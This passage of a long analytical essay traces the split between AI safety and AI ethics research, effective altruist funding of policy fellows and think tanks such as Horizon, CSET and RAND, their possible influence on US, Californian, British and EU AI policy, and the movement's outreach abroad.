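But the 83.1 per cent figure seems to leave out most of the mixed authors, who work on both safety and ethics. They make up 51 per cent of the network's 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. Those figures imply about 2.8 safety pairs and 2.1 ethics pairs for every pair that crosses the divide, so 4.9 of every 5.9 pairs, or 83.1 per cent, are within one camp. This calculation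 doesn't count any pair that includes a mixed author. Researchers who work on only one subject do mostly write with others in the same camp, but they are a minority of the authors with at least two papers.

The keywords also affect the result. "Interpretability" and "AI robustness" are on the safety list, so a paper can count as safety research even if it doesn't address catastrophe. "AI governance" is on the ethics list, so a paper in Dafoe's tradition could count as ethics.

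Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship links separate one author from another.

| Pairs of authors connected within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Pairs from opposite camps are the hardest to connect within three steps. Within five steps, they are easier to connect than two ethics authors, probably because ethics researchers form a looser network. The 16.9 per cent is still below the 21.5 per cent that Roytburg and Miller would expect from randomly shuffled labels, so the gap is real but smaller than 83.1 per cent suggests.

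One network study describes the connections between the safety and ethics camps as fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9 per cent, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any division between the camps.

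The study omits journals, company reports and preprints, and people can read each other's work without writing papers together. It also starts in 2020, after all the early agendas except Olah's, so it can't show whether effective altruism caused the split.

### Who decides what counts as safety

Funders, conference organisers and researchers decide in practice what counts as AI safety, and their choice affects which experts governments consult. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They suspect that many safety researchers would agree if asked, but that the field often treats safety as a matter of future catastrophes. As evidence they quote MIRI, the welcome page of a forum for alignment researchers, and a 2021 paper that defined machine-learning safety with an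 "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Because they chose the examples themselves, this evidence shows that the narrow usage exists but not how common it is.

Critics' best argument against the boundary around safety research is that it separates problems with the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in the text it learned from. Two teams could also run similar experiments on today's models, and only the one that claimed to be preparing for future systems would count as doing safety research.

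Critics of the narrow definition object that it excludes discrimination, labour abuses and surveillance before anyone has compared the harms. *Concrete Problems* defines an accident starting from what the designer had in mind, so a camera network that tracks protesters exactly as the police wanted does not count as one. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe tested the framework by matching a real case to each of three of the five problems and looking for what the framework missed.

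Defenders can reply that every field specialises, and that nobody blames earthquake researchers for ignoring house fires. This is a good defence of *Concrete Problems*, which named the subjects it was leaving to others. It is less convincing when specialists in one kind of harm call their work "AI safety", because an official who invites "AI safety experts" to discuss a law may reasonably assume that their expertise includes workplace surveillance.

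A broader field might neglect catastrophes in turn. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced the most harm. They suspect that it would not. Their real disagreement with longtermists is over this estimate, because anyone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic could judge every project on its merits and still put catastrophes first. Even their broad definition leaves out much of AI ethics, including most questions about power and legitimacy. If a worker says that her employer has no right to watch her, whether or not it harms her, her objection belongs to another field.

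### What lasted

Work on learning from human judgement, which helped make ChatGPT popular, has had the most practical success. Many engineers who now use it would not call it safety research. Companies also still study reward hacking and scalable oversight, though their commitment has varied. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to supervise systems more capable than people and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, but disbanded it within a year. Anthropic now uses interpretability in its checks on new models before release.

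Governments have taken up deliberate misuse, which *Concrete Problems* left outside its scope. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests whether models can help with things like cyberattacks. The equivalent American body has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The search for a general penalty on side effects has had much less influence on language models, which developers steer mainly with examples, feedback and written rules. The mathematics of idealised agents has fared worst. A few researchers still work on it, but in 2024 MIRI itself shifted its focus from technical research to communications and policy.

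## How funded experts and proposals entered government

Members of the United States Congress have few staff who understand AI, so they depend on outsiders to explain it. Congress once had its own agency to explain technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports for committees from 1972 until Congress abolished it in the 1990s. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation describes aides who come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

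Starting in 2019, donors with ties to effective altruism funded think tanks that advise officials on AI, and fellowships that train people and pay them to work in government offices. Fellows brief politicians, help draft bills and often move into permanent jobs.

### From a grant to a government job

Open Philanthropy started small, with $593,540 in March 2020 for people exploring careers in AI policy (*Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support*). In 2021 it advertised a more organised programme, the Technology Policy Fellowship, for people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. It expected most fellows to have no policy experience.

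Fellows chosen for think tanks and federal agencies would train part-time for eight weeks and spend a weekend in Washington. They then had two months to find an office that would take them, and received interview coaching and introductions to the people hiring. A placement lasted six or 12 months, and the fellow could stay for a second term if the office and Open Philanthropy agreed. Fellows in Congress could expect to prepare for hearings, educate members about technology and draft legislation.

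Offices had good reason to accept fellows, because they got an expert at no cost. Open Philanthropy noted that a similar programme, TechCongress, had received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. With that many offers, a fellow who cares about AI risk can choose an office that is writing AI law.

The 2022 fellowship cost $2,869,940, and Open Philanthropy published the names of the 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten went to think tanks and other organisations outside government, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. One of the Senate fellows joined the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who by 2023 was helping the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation.

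In 2022, the consultants who ran the programme turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, led by Remco Zwetsloot. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress and federal agencies. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

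Horizon's more recent funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists tax filings that include $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage accounts through which other people donate, and the filings don't name those donors.

By the summer of 2026, Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). It was recruiting fellows for 2027, who can stay in Washington for up to two years. Opportunity Desk (2026) describes a new senior tier for people with about 12 years' experience, who will advise top officials. Horizon also runs an online programme for people entering AI policy, which La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026)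 advertised to students. Every fellow who finished a placement had stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated fundraising page.

### CSET and RAND

Open Philanthropy had made a much larger grant earlier, in January 2019, when it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents. It also worried that CSET might lead to premature regulation.

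Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million and then $38.9 million in 2021, for a total of about $102 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that the money would fund the centre through 2025. CSET studies how AI affects security, including its use in the military, cyberattacks and biotechnology, according to the Hewlett Foundation's 2024 grant description, *Georgetown University*.

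CSET also set out to prepare people for "key roles within the policy community", and several of its staff took such roles. Zwetsloot had worked there before Horizon. Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and used the 1970 personnel law to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, according to government records cited in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

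Matheny left the White House in 2022 to run RAND, a long-established think tank with close ties to the American military. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. He used it for a research fund and a technology policy training programme, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million in October, partly for RAND's graduate school and a new centre on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

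Open Philanthropy gave RAND two more gifts in 2024, of $2.5 million and $5 million, and also gave $6 million for its Technology and Security Policy Center. A further $2.5 million from May 2025, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, brings the total to $32 million. The money still supported the training programme, the graduate school and the China centre in 2025. A separate gift paid for work on biosecurity. Politico reported it as $10 million, but Open Philanthropy lists it as $14 million.

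### What Politico reported, and the replies

Most people in Washington first heard about this network in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article reported that Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was preparing a plan to license AI developers, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs showed two fellows at a closed Senate meeting on AI.

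Politico had less evidence about what the fellows did. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Heinrich's spokesperson said senior aides always supervised his fellow.

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that he wanted it kept off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the draft was not final. Alstott testified to a Senate panel in September. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his own fear of AI.

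Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on subjects where their funders have policy interests. He described Horizon as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That overstates the connection, since most fellows did not come from AI companies. However, Horizon's original funder had financial and personal ties to two AI companies.

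David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared Horizon to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that only looked independent. His objection is harder to answer because a member of Congress who takes on a fellow should know who is paying, whatever anyone's motives are.

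Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, choose offices for its fellows or select applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. Open Philanthropy had written in 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also welcomed "ideological diversity". People who already worry about those risks are more likely to apply to such a programme, even if nobody tests their views. The fellows disagree with one another, and the Washington Examiner found that some had published essays against apocalyptic predictions about AI and against burdensome regulation.

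Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that money motivated the donors or the people they funded. He also told Politico that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. Under the original arrangement, however, Open Philanthropy had a say in whether fellows stayed for a second term. RAND said that its rules prevented any funder from influencing its conclusions. Critics quoted by Politico also feared that licensing would protect the largest AI companies, but Levine disputed this.

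Some people with similar aims did not depend on Open Philanthropy. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described two groups. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, founded one and was paying for it himself. Daniel Colson, who had once helped run a project to start EA student groups at every college, started the other with money from anonymous technology and finance donors. Colson's organisation said it had already met two dozen lawmakers.

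### Other fellowships and company lobbyists

Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out to Politico that other organisations pay for fellows in Congress. One of these, TechCongress, had placed 140 technology experts by early 2026, with 16 more starting that year, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). About two thirds of its graduates move into public service or nonprofits. One graduate, Victoria Houed, had hoped to work on consumer protection but ended up in the House Speaker's office, where she helped write an antitrust report. She later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department.

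The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a fellowship for scientists since 1973. In 2019 about 100 offices were interested in its 30 congressional fellows. The AAAS fellowship and TechCongress cover science or technology broadly, whereas Horizon began with a donor whose main interests in the area were AI and biosecurity. Horizon has also given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

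Effective altruists were not the first to pay for officials either. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

AI companies have much larger budgets. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Good Ventures' 2023 gift to Horizon was less than half of Meta's total. But Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI, and its lobbyists are known to represent the company, whereas a fellow works inside a government office, where colleagues may see them as neutral.

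Election spending is even larger. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that a group backed by technology investors planned to spend up to $125 million on the 2026 elections. A rival group that wants stricter rules hoped to raise $50 million, including $20 million from Anthropic.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supports technology fellowships but asked Transformer why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself. Zwetsloot has also said he hopes such programmes will one day be unnecessary.

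### A test of influence

A fellow's presence in an office is weak evidence that the fellow changed a law. A stronger case for influence would show that a donor or group wanted a policy, that someone they funded was in a position to promote it and proposed wording for it, and that the government adopted similar wording. It would also have to rule out other explanations, such as that officials already wanted the policy or that companies had asked for it.

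Federal licensing fails this test at the adoption step because Congress never passed a licensing law. Alstott had written a draft, Matheny had recommended licensing to Congress, and Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow. Three other cases got further than licensing did.

| Evidence of influence | Biden's reporting rule | California's SB 1047 | Britain's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Documented | Documented | Documented |
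| Funded person in position | Documented at RAND | Documented at an outside group | Partly documented |
| Proposed text | Reported, but the drafts are not public | Documented | Not documented |
| Result | Adopted in 2023, revoked in 2025 | Vetoed in 2024, with a milder law in 2025 | Opened in 2023 |
| Other explanations | Strong | Moderate | Strong |

### Biden's reporting threshold

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it had performed in safety tests. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was trained with about a fifth of that number of operations, according to outside estimates. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold. President Trump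 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Good evidence indicates that RAND contributed. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". That December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4. Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's report in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

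Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September testimony. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already helping with it, he may have recommended things the White House had decided to do. Cruz was also hostile to the order, which he presented as a plan to control speech, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies.

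The White House could have arrived at a computing threshold without RAND. In October 2022 it had restricted chip exports to China based on the chips' computing performance, a policy Buchanan helped design. In May 2023 Sam Altman had asked Congress to license powerful models, and in July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The order was also milder than Alstott's proposal, since it sought information from companies but did not require them to get a licence.

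RAND staff probably helped write section 4. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell who proposed the 10²⁶ figure, or whether the order would have included a threshold if RAND had not been involved.

### SB 1047 and later state laws

The clearest documented link is SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued companies that failed to comply.

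In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, usually because it suggested the idea or helped with the text. One of SB 1047's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. The group's aim and its part in the proposal are therefore on record. Any claim that Open Philanthropy's money helped pay for the campaign is an inference, because the grant went to the charity itself, before the bill existed.

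The other sponsors had different backgrounds. Encode Justice was a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, supported the bill's plan for a public computing cluster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out the shutdown rule. An expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto influenced the new law. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, helped lead the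 group.

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It also requires developers of the most powerful models to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it creates an office to oversee these developers.

Biden's order and both of Wiener's bills used the same number, but the bills' drafters could have copied it from the order without any contact with effective altruists. The shared number therefore doesn't establish that RAND influenced the state laws.

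### Britain's taskforce, summit and institute

The British government brought in safety researchers as staff and advisers. In June 2023 it appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair its new AI taskforce. He had published an essay that April calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". The taskforce's advisers included Paul Christiano and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and it worked with the Center for AI Safety and the evaluation group now called METR. Jade Leung, who had helped run GovAI in Oxford and then worked at OpenAI, later became chief technology officer of the taskforce's successor.

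Politico's October 2023 article overstated the influence of effective altruism when it claimed that researchers with ties to the movement "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The taskforce had no regulatory powers, and its advisers also included the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

The government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and also mentioned bias and privacy. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced at the summit that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The institute can exceed normal civil service pay limits to attract experts, according to Transformer, so it doesn't need a donor to pay them.

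The personal links are well documented, but the claim that they caused Sunak to act is only an inference. The government announced £100 million for the taskforce two months before it appointed Hogarth, so his advice as chair can't explain the decision. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in technology, and he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May. Those meetings are not a wholly separate explanation, because some of the leaders had been in contact with the safety community for years.

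### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. He had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and advised Open Philanthropy, and critics attacked the appointment because of his ties to effective altruism.

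The objections had started before the announcement. In March the technology site VentureBeat quoted anonymous sources who said that some NIST staff were threatening to resign because they feared that Christiano's beliefs would compromise the agency's objectivity. *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, in the Daily Beast, placed the appointment in a wider pattern of effective altruist influence. The Federalist (2024), a conservative website, wrote of an "infiltration" and noted that Moskovitz had met Biden after spending over $50 million to help elect him. The donation and the meeting do not show that Moskovitz had any part in choosing Christiano. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes later attacks on the whole movement by members of the Trump administration.

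The Federalist also claimed that Christiano saw a "50/50" chance of AI causing human extinction. In an April 2023 post, he had estimated a 20 per cent chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He gave a separate figure of 46 per cent for humanity irreversibly damaging its future in any way, including ways that leave people alive.

Christiano's experience is a simpler explanation for his appointment. He had helped develop the method of training models on people's judgements, and his research centre had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. Few people had comparable experience, although hiring from such a small group made the institute more likely to share that group's assumptions. Christiano's ties to Open Philanthropy are documented, but there is no public evidence that it arranged the job. Unlike a Horizon fellow, he was a government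 employee.

In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models before and after release. The companies took part voluntarily, so Christiano's team had no power to block a model it considered dangerous.

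## How outreach spread to continental Europe, East Asia and Australia

In its first years, effective altruism had few members outside the United States and Britain. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that between 85 and 91 per cent of the earliest members lived in those two countries. Among people who had joined since 2017, half or more lived somewhere else. (The survey asked only where people lived at the time, so some may have moved after joining.)

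The ideas tend to spread to a new country through similar steps. Someone translates a few articles, or shares them in English, and a few readers start a local group. Members travel to a regional EAGx conference and take an online course on AI safety. A donor then pays one of them to organise full-time, and eventually a few of the most committed members set up a research or policy body with its own name and board. Many groups skip steps or take them in a different order.

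Local groups seem to matter more in newer communities. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss found that 21.9 per cent of American respondents and 25.8 per cent of British ones belonged to a group, compared with 40 to 80 per cent in many other countries. They warn that an energetic organiser in a small country can get nearly every member to fill in the survey, which inflates the figure.

Many of these groups rely on an online course from BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives 400 participants for its first AI safety course in 2022, 3,500 people trained in 2024, and a total of more than 10,000 by 2026, but doesn't break these figures down by country. The best indication of the course's reach is BlueDot's older estimate that more than 100 local groups around the world were using its curricula, without any encouragement from the organisation.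 BlueDot has moved closer to the old centres of the field, first to London and then, in 2026, to San Francisco.

The forum post *Why not just send people to BlueDot* argues for running local courses even though BlueDot already offers one, on the grounds that a young person who is already interested may be perfectly happy with a less professional course. A commenter asked whether newcomers would be better off with the best course available, and the writer replied that a live course was more useful than reading the curriculum alone. AI Safety Collab tries to combine the two approaches by giving local groups a ready-made eight-week course, with materials from BlueDot or a French textbook. It reported that 63 per cent of participants in earlier rounds had finished.

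### Where effective altruists live

The United States still has by far the most respondents to the EA Survey, but its share has fallen.

| Country of residence | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39% | 34.4% |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 13.5% |
| Germany | 7% | 7.0% |
| Australia | 5% | 3.9% |
| Canada | 4% | 4.8% |
| Everywhere else | 31% | about 36% |

In 2018, 22 per cent of survey respondents were in the "everywhere else" category. Much of the growth came from continental Europe, which had 24 per cent of respondents in the 2019 edition of Rethink Priorities' *Geographic Distribution of EAs* and 32 per cent in 2024. By 2024 the Netherlands, with 5.8 per cent, had overtaken both Canada and Australia. China and India together had 1.4 per cent in 2019. Elsey and Moss think the shift away from America and Britain may have slowed or stopped since 2022.

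Because the survey covers every cause, these shares can't show how many people in Germany or Japan work on AI safety.

Students made up 28.2 per cent of respondents in continental Europe in 2024, against 15.5 per cent in the United States. Many members also move between countries. In Switzerland, 62 per cent of respondents came from another country, mostly Germany. In Britain, which has many of the movement's jobs, about a third came from abroad. A group in a small country can therefore lose its best organisers to London even if it recruits well.

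### The argument about translation

In 2018 Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advised effective altruists to put off most translation. Todd, who had lived in China for almost a year, argued in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* that a bad first impression is very hard to undo. 80,000 Hours had learned this from its outreach in English, where many people still thought "earning to give" was its main message even though it had said many times that this was not usually the highest-impact option.

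Translation into Chinese raised further problems. The first translation of "effective altruism" used a word that implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and could be mistaken for a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. Todd doubted that a case built on giving to African charities would work in China, where few people give abroad. He suggested that a Chinese writer might begin with Mozi, a philosopher of around 400 BC who taught universal concern for others, and leave out Peter Singer.

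Todd wanted effective altruists to find a few people who knew both the ideas and the local culture, and to build a community of about 100 before writing much material. He acknowledged an apparent chicken-and-egg problem, since people who can't read about an idea are unlikely to turn up to discuss it, but argued that personal referral had brought more people into the movement than the media had.

Four years later, Open Philanthropy offered to pay for translations into most languages with more than five million speakers (Rose and Waldmann, 2022, *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*). The reading list included the AI safety course that became BlueDot's, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* and Robert Miles's videos on AI safety. Rose agreed with Todd that some languages carried political risks, but he saw no reason to keep delaying translations into French, Spanish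 or Japanese. Todd had said that Japanese, Chinese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest, but Open Philanthropy's list of example languages included all of them except Chinese.

By then Todd had partly come round to Rose's position. In a comment on his own post, he said he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and that expansion had become a higher priority. He still wanted a capable team of native speakers to come first.

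Good translators were hard to find. A group translating into Russian reported that Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80 per cent of the translators who sent in a test passage. Most readers didn't notice the errors if the translation read well. Open Philanthropy made about 40 grants, worth around $950,000 in total. It closed the scheme in November 2023 because its team was too small to manage so many part-time projects, and invited applications from full-time teams instead.

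Nobody knows how many people the translations brought in. One commenter proposed a test in which Open Philanthropy would delay funding for some randomly chosen languages by a year or two and compare the results. Rose thought the drawbacks of a delay were too great and that there were too few languages to produce a reliable result. He was probably right about the statistics, but without a test his disagreement with Todd remains unresolved.

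### France

The French organisers began by recruiting people, much as Todd had advised. EffiSciences, a nonprofit, was founded in January 2022 to get French researchers working on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Its AI team reached about 700 students in a year at the universities that train many of the country's top scientists. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, gives an unusually frank account of what worked.

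The most successful programme was a ten-day camp called ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good). Two teachers and 16 to 20 students rented a lodge in the countryside. In the first days they programmed for about seven hours a day, building a small language model from scratch, and heard talks on AI risk in the evenings. After two camps, 16 of the 36 participants were highly involved in AI safety. Two hackathons cost about €12,000 and attracted 150 students, but only three became highly involved. Self-study groups disbanded when nobody kept up the meetings.

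EffiSciences estimated that the two camps had produced the equivalent of 7.4 full-time people who would not otherwise have been working on AI safety. At about €900 per participant, each of these cost roughly €4,400. That very low figure relies on the organisers' judgement of their own students, and covers only the months ahead. The organisers also found that many graduates couldn't get a first internship, because France had almost no employers in the field.

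In March 2024, members of this circle founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris. CeSIA started with eight employees and took over the university courses, including one at the École Normale Supérieure. It also advised YouTubers, one of whom made a video with more than three million views. When its staff explain the risks, they show failures of existing systems and avoid theoretical points such as Bostrom's claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal.

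CeSIA's early funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that promotes effective giving. All three have ties to effective altruism. The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the camps. In its launch announcement, the centre calls itself an AI safety organisation and doesn't mention effective altruism.

The camp has since become a separate organisation, ML4Good. People from the first French camp started a group in Lausanne and ran their own version. ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* lists other camps in Germany, Britain, Italy and Latin America. By 2025 ML4Good was teaching about 250 students a year, according to CeSIA. In 2026 it was recruiting for two autumn camps in France and expected to add one in East Asia.

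### Prague and the European network

Prague became a centre for AI safety without a large technology industry or much government interest. In the 2020 survey, Czech effective altruists rated existential risks higher than respondents in the United States, Britain or New Zealand did, according to Rethink Priorities. Organisers in Prague have run a summer school on AI alignment since 2018, and the city hosted an EAGx conference in 2022.

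Jan Kulveit, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, returned to Prague and set up the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University. It studies what happens when many AI systems and people interact, which the early research agendas largely ignored. In January 2025 Kulveit and several co-authors published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argued that people could lose control even if no AI seized it. If AI does most of the work, for instance, governments may depend less on taxes from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

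The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) began in 2023 to connect people in cities too small to support their own AI safety field. It introduces organisers to one another and helps newcomers find events and collaborators. ENAIS member Jonathan Claybrough sat on CeSIA's first board.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose AI

European groups had a political opportunity that American ones lacked, because the European Union was passing an AI law. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by its intended use. A program for screening job applicants would face strict rules, but the draft didn't mention models that could do thousands of things and so had no single intended use.

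The Future of Life Institute, which had endorsed effective altruism's definition and shares some of its donors, lobbied to close this gap. It argued that companies that build general-purpose systems should have their own duties, since a small firm that buys access to a model can't easily test or repair it. In 2023 The Future Society, another policy nonprofit, proposed sorting models into tiers, with stricter rules for the most capable.

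The final law did both. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. Some safety advocates had wanted companies to need a licence, but the law doesn't require one. These duties have applied since August 2025.

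Lobbyists with ties to effective altruism started early and asked for something close to what the EU adopted, but many others wanted similar rules. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation, and made it hard to defend a law that ignored such systems. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru and researchers at the AI Now Institute, among the best-known critics of effective altruism's approach to AI, also called for the law to cover general-purpose models. The opposition came mainly from companies and, in the last weeks, from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted the developers of these models to regulate themselves. The law would probably have covered general-purpose AI without the effective altruist lobbying. The separate tier for the most powerful models is closer to what the safety groups in particular wanted.

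They had more direct influence on the code of practice that explains how companies can comply. The EU's AI Office appointed independent experts to draft it, including Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and about a thousand organisations and individuals could comment. CeSIA and its director, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, took part. The final version, from July 2025, asks developers of the riskiest models to plan for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

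### China

Chinese institutions have their own reasons for studying AI safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped publish a set of AI principles in 2019, and in 2023 the government issued rules for generative AI that focused mainly on political content and social stability. Both can be explained without the influence of effective altruists in Oxford or California. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises safe AI may be thinking of censorship, cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control.

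Brian Tse, a former GovAI affiliate, founded Concordia AI in Beijing. It advises Chinese companies and explains Chinese safety research to foreigners. It calls itself a social enterprise and says that no government or political group funds it. Its public description focuses on AI safety and does not mention effective altruism. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a major state-backed institute. The laboratory's involvement means the framework is partly the work of an established Chinese institution, despite Tse's earlier connection to GovAI.

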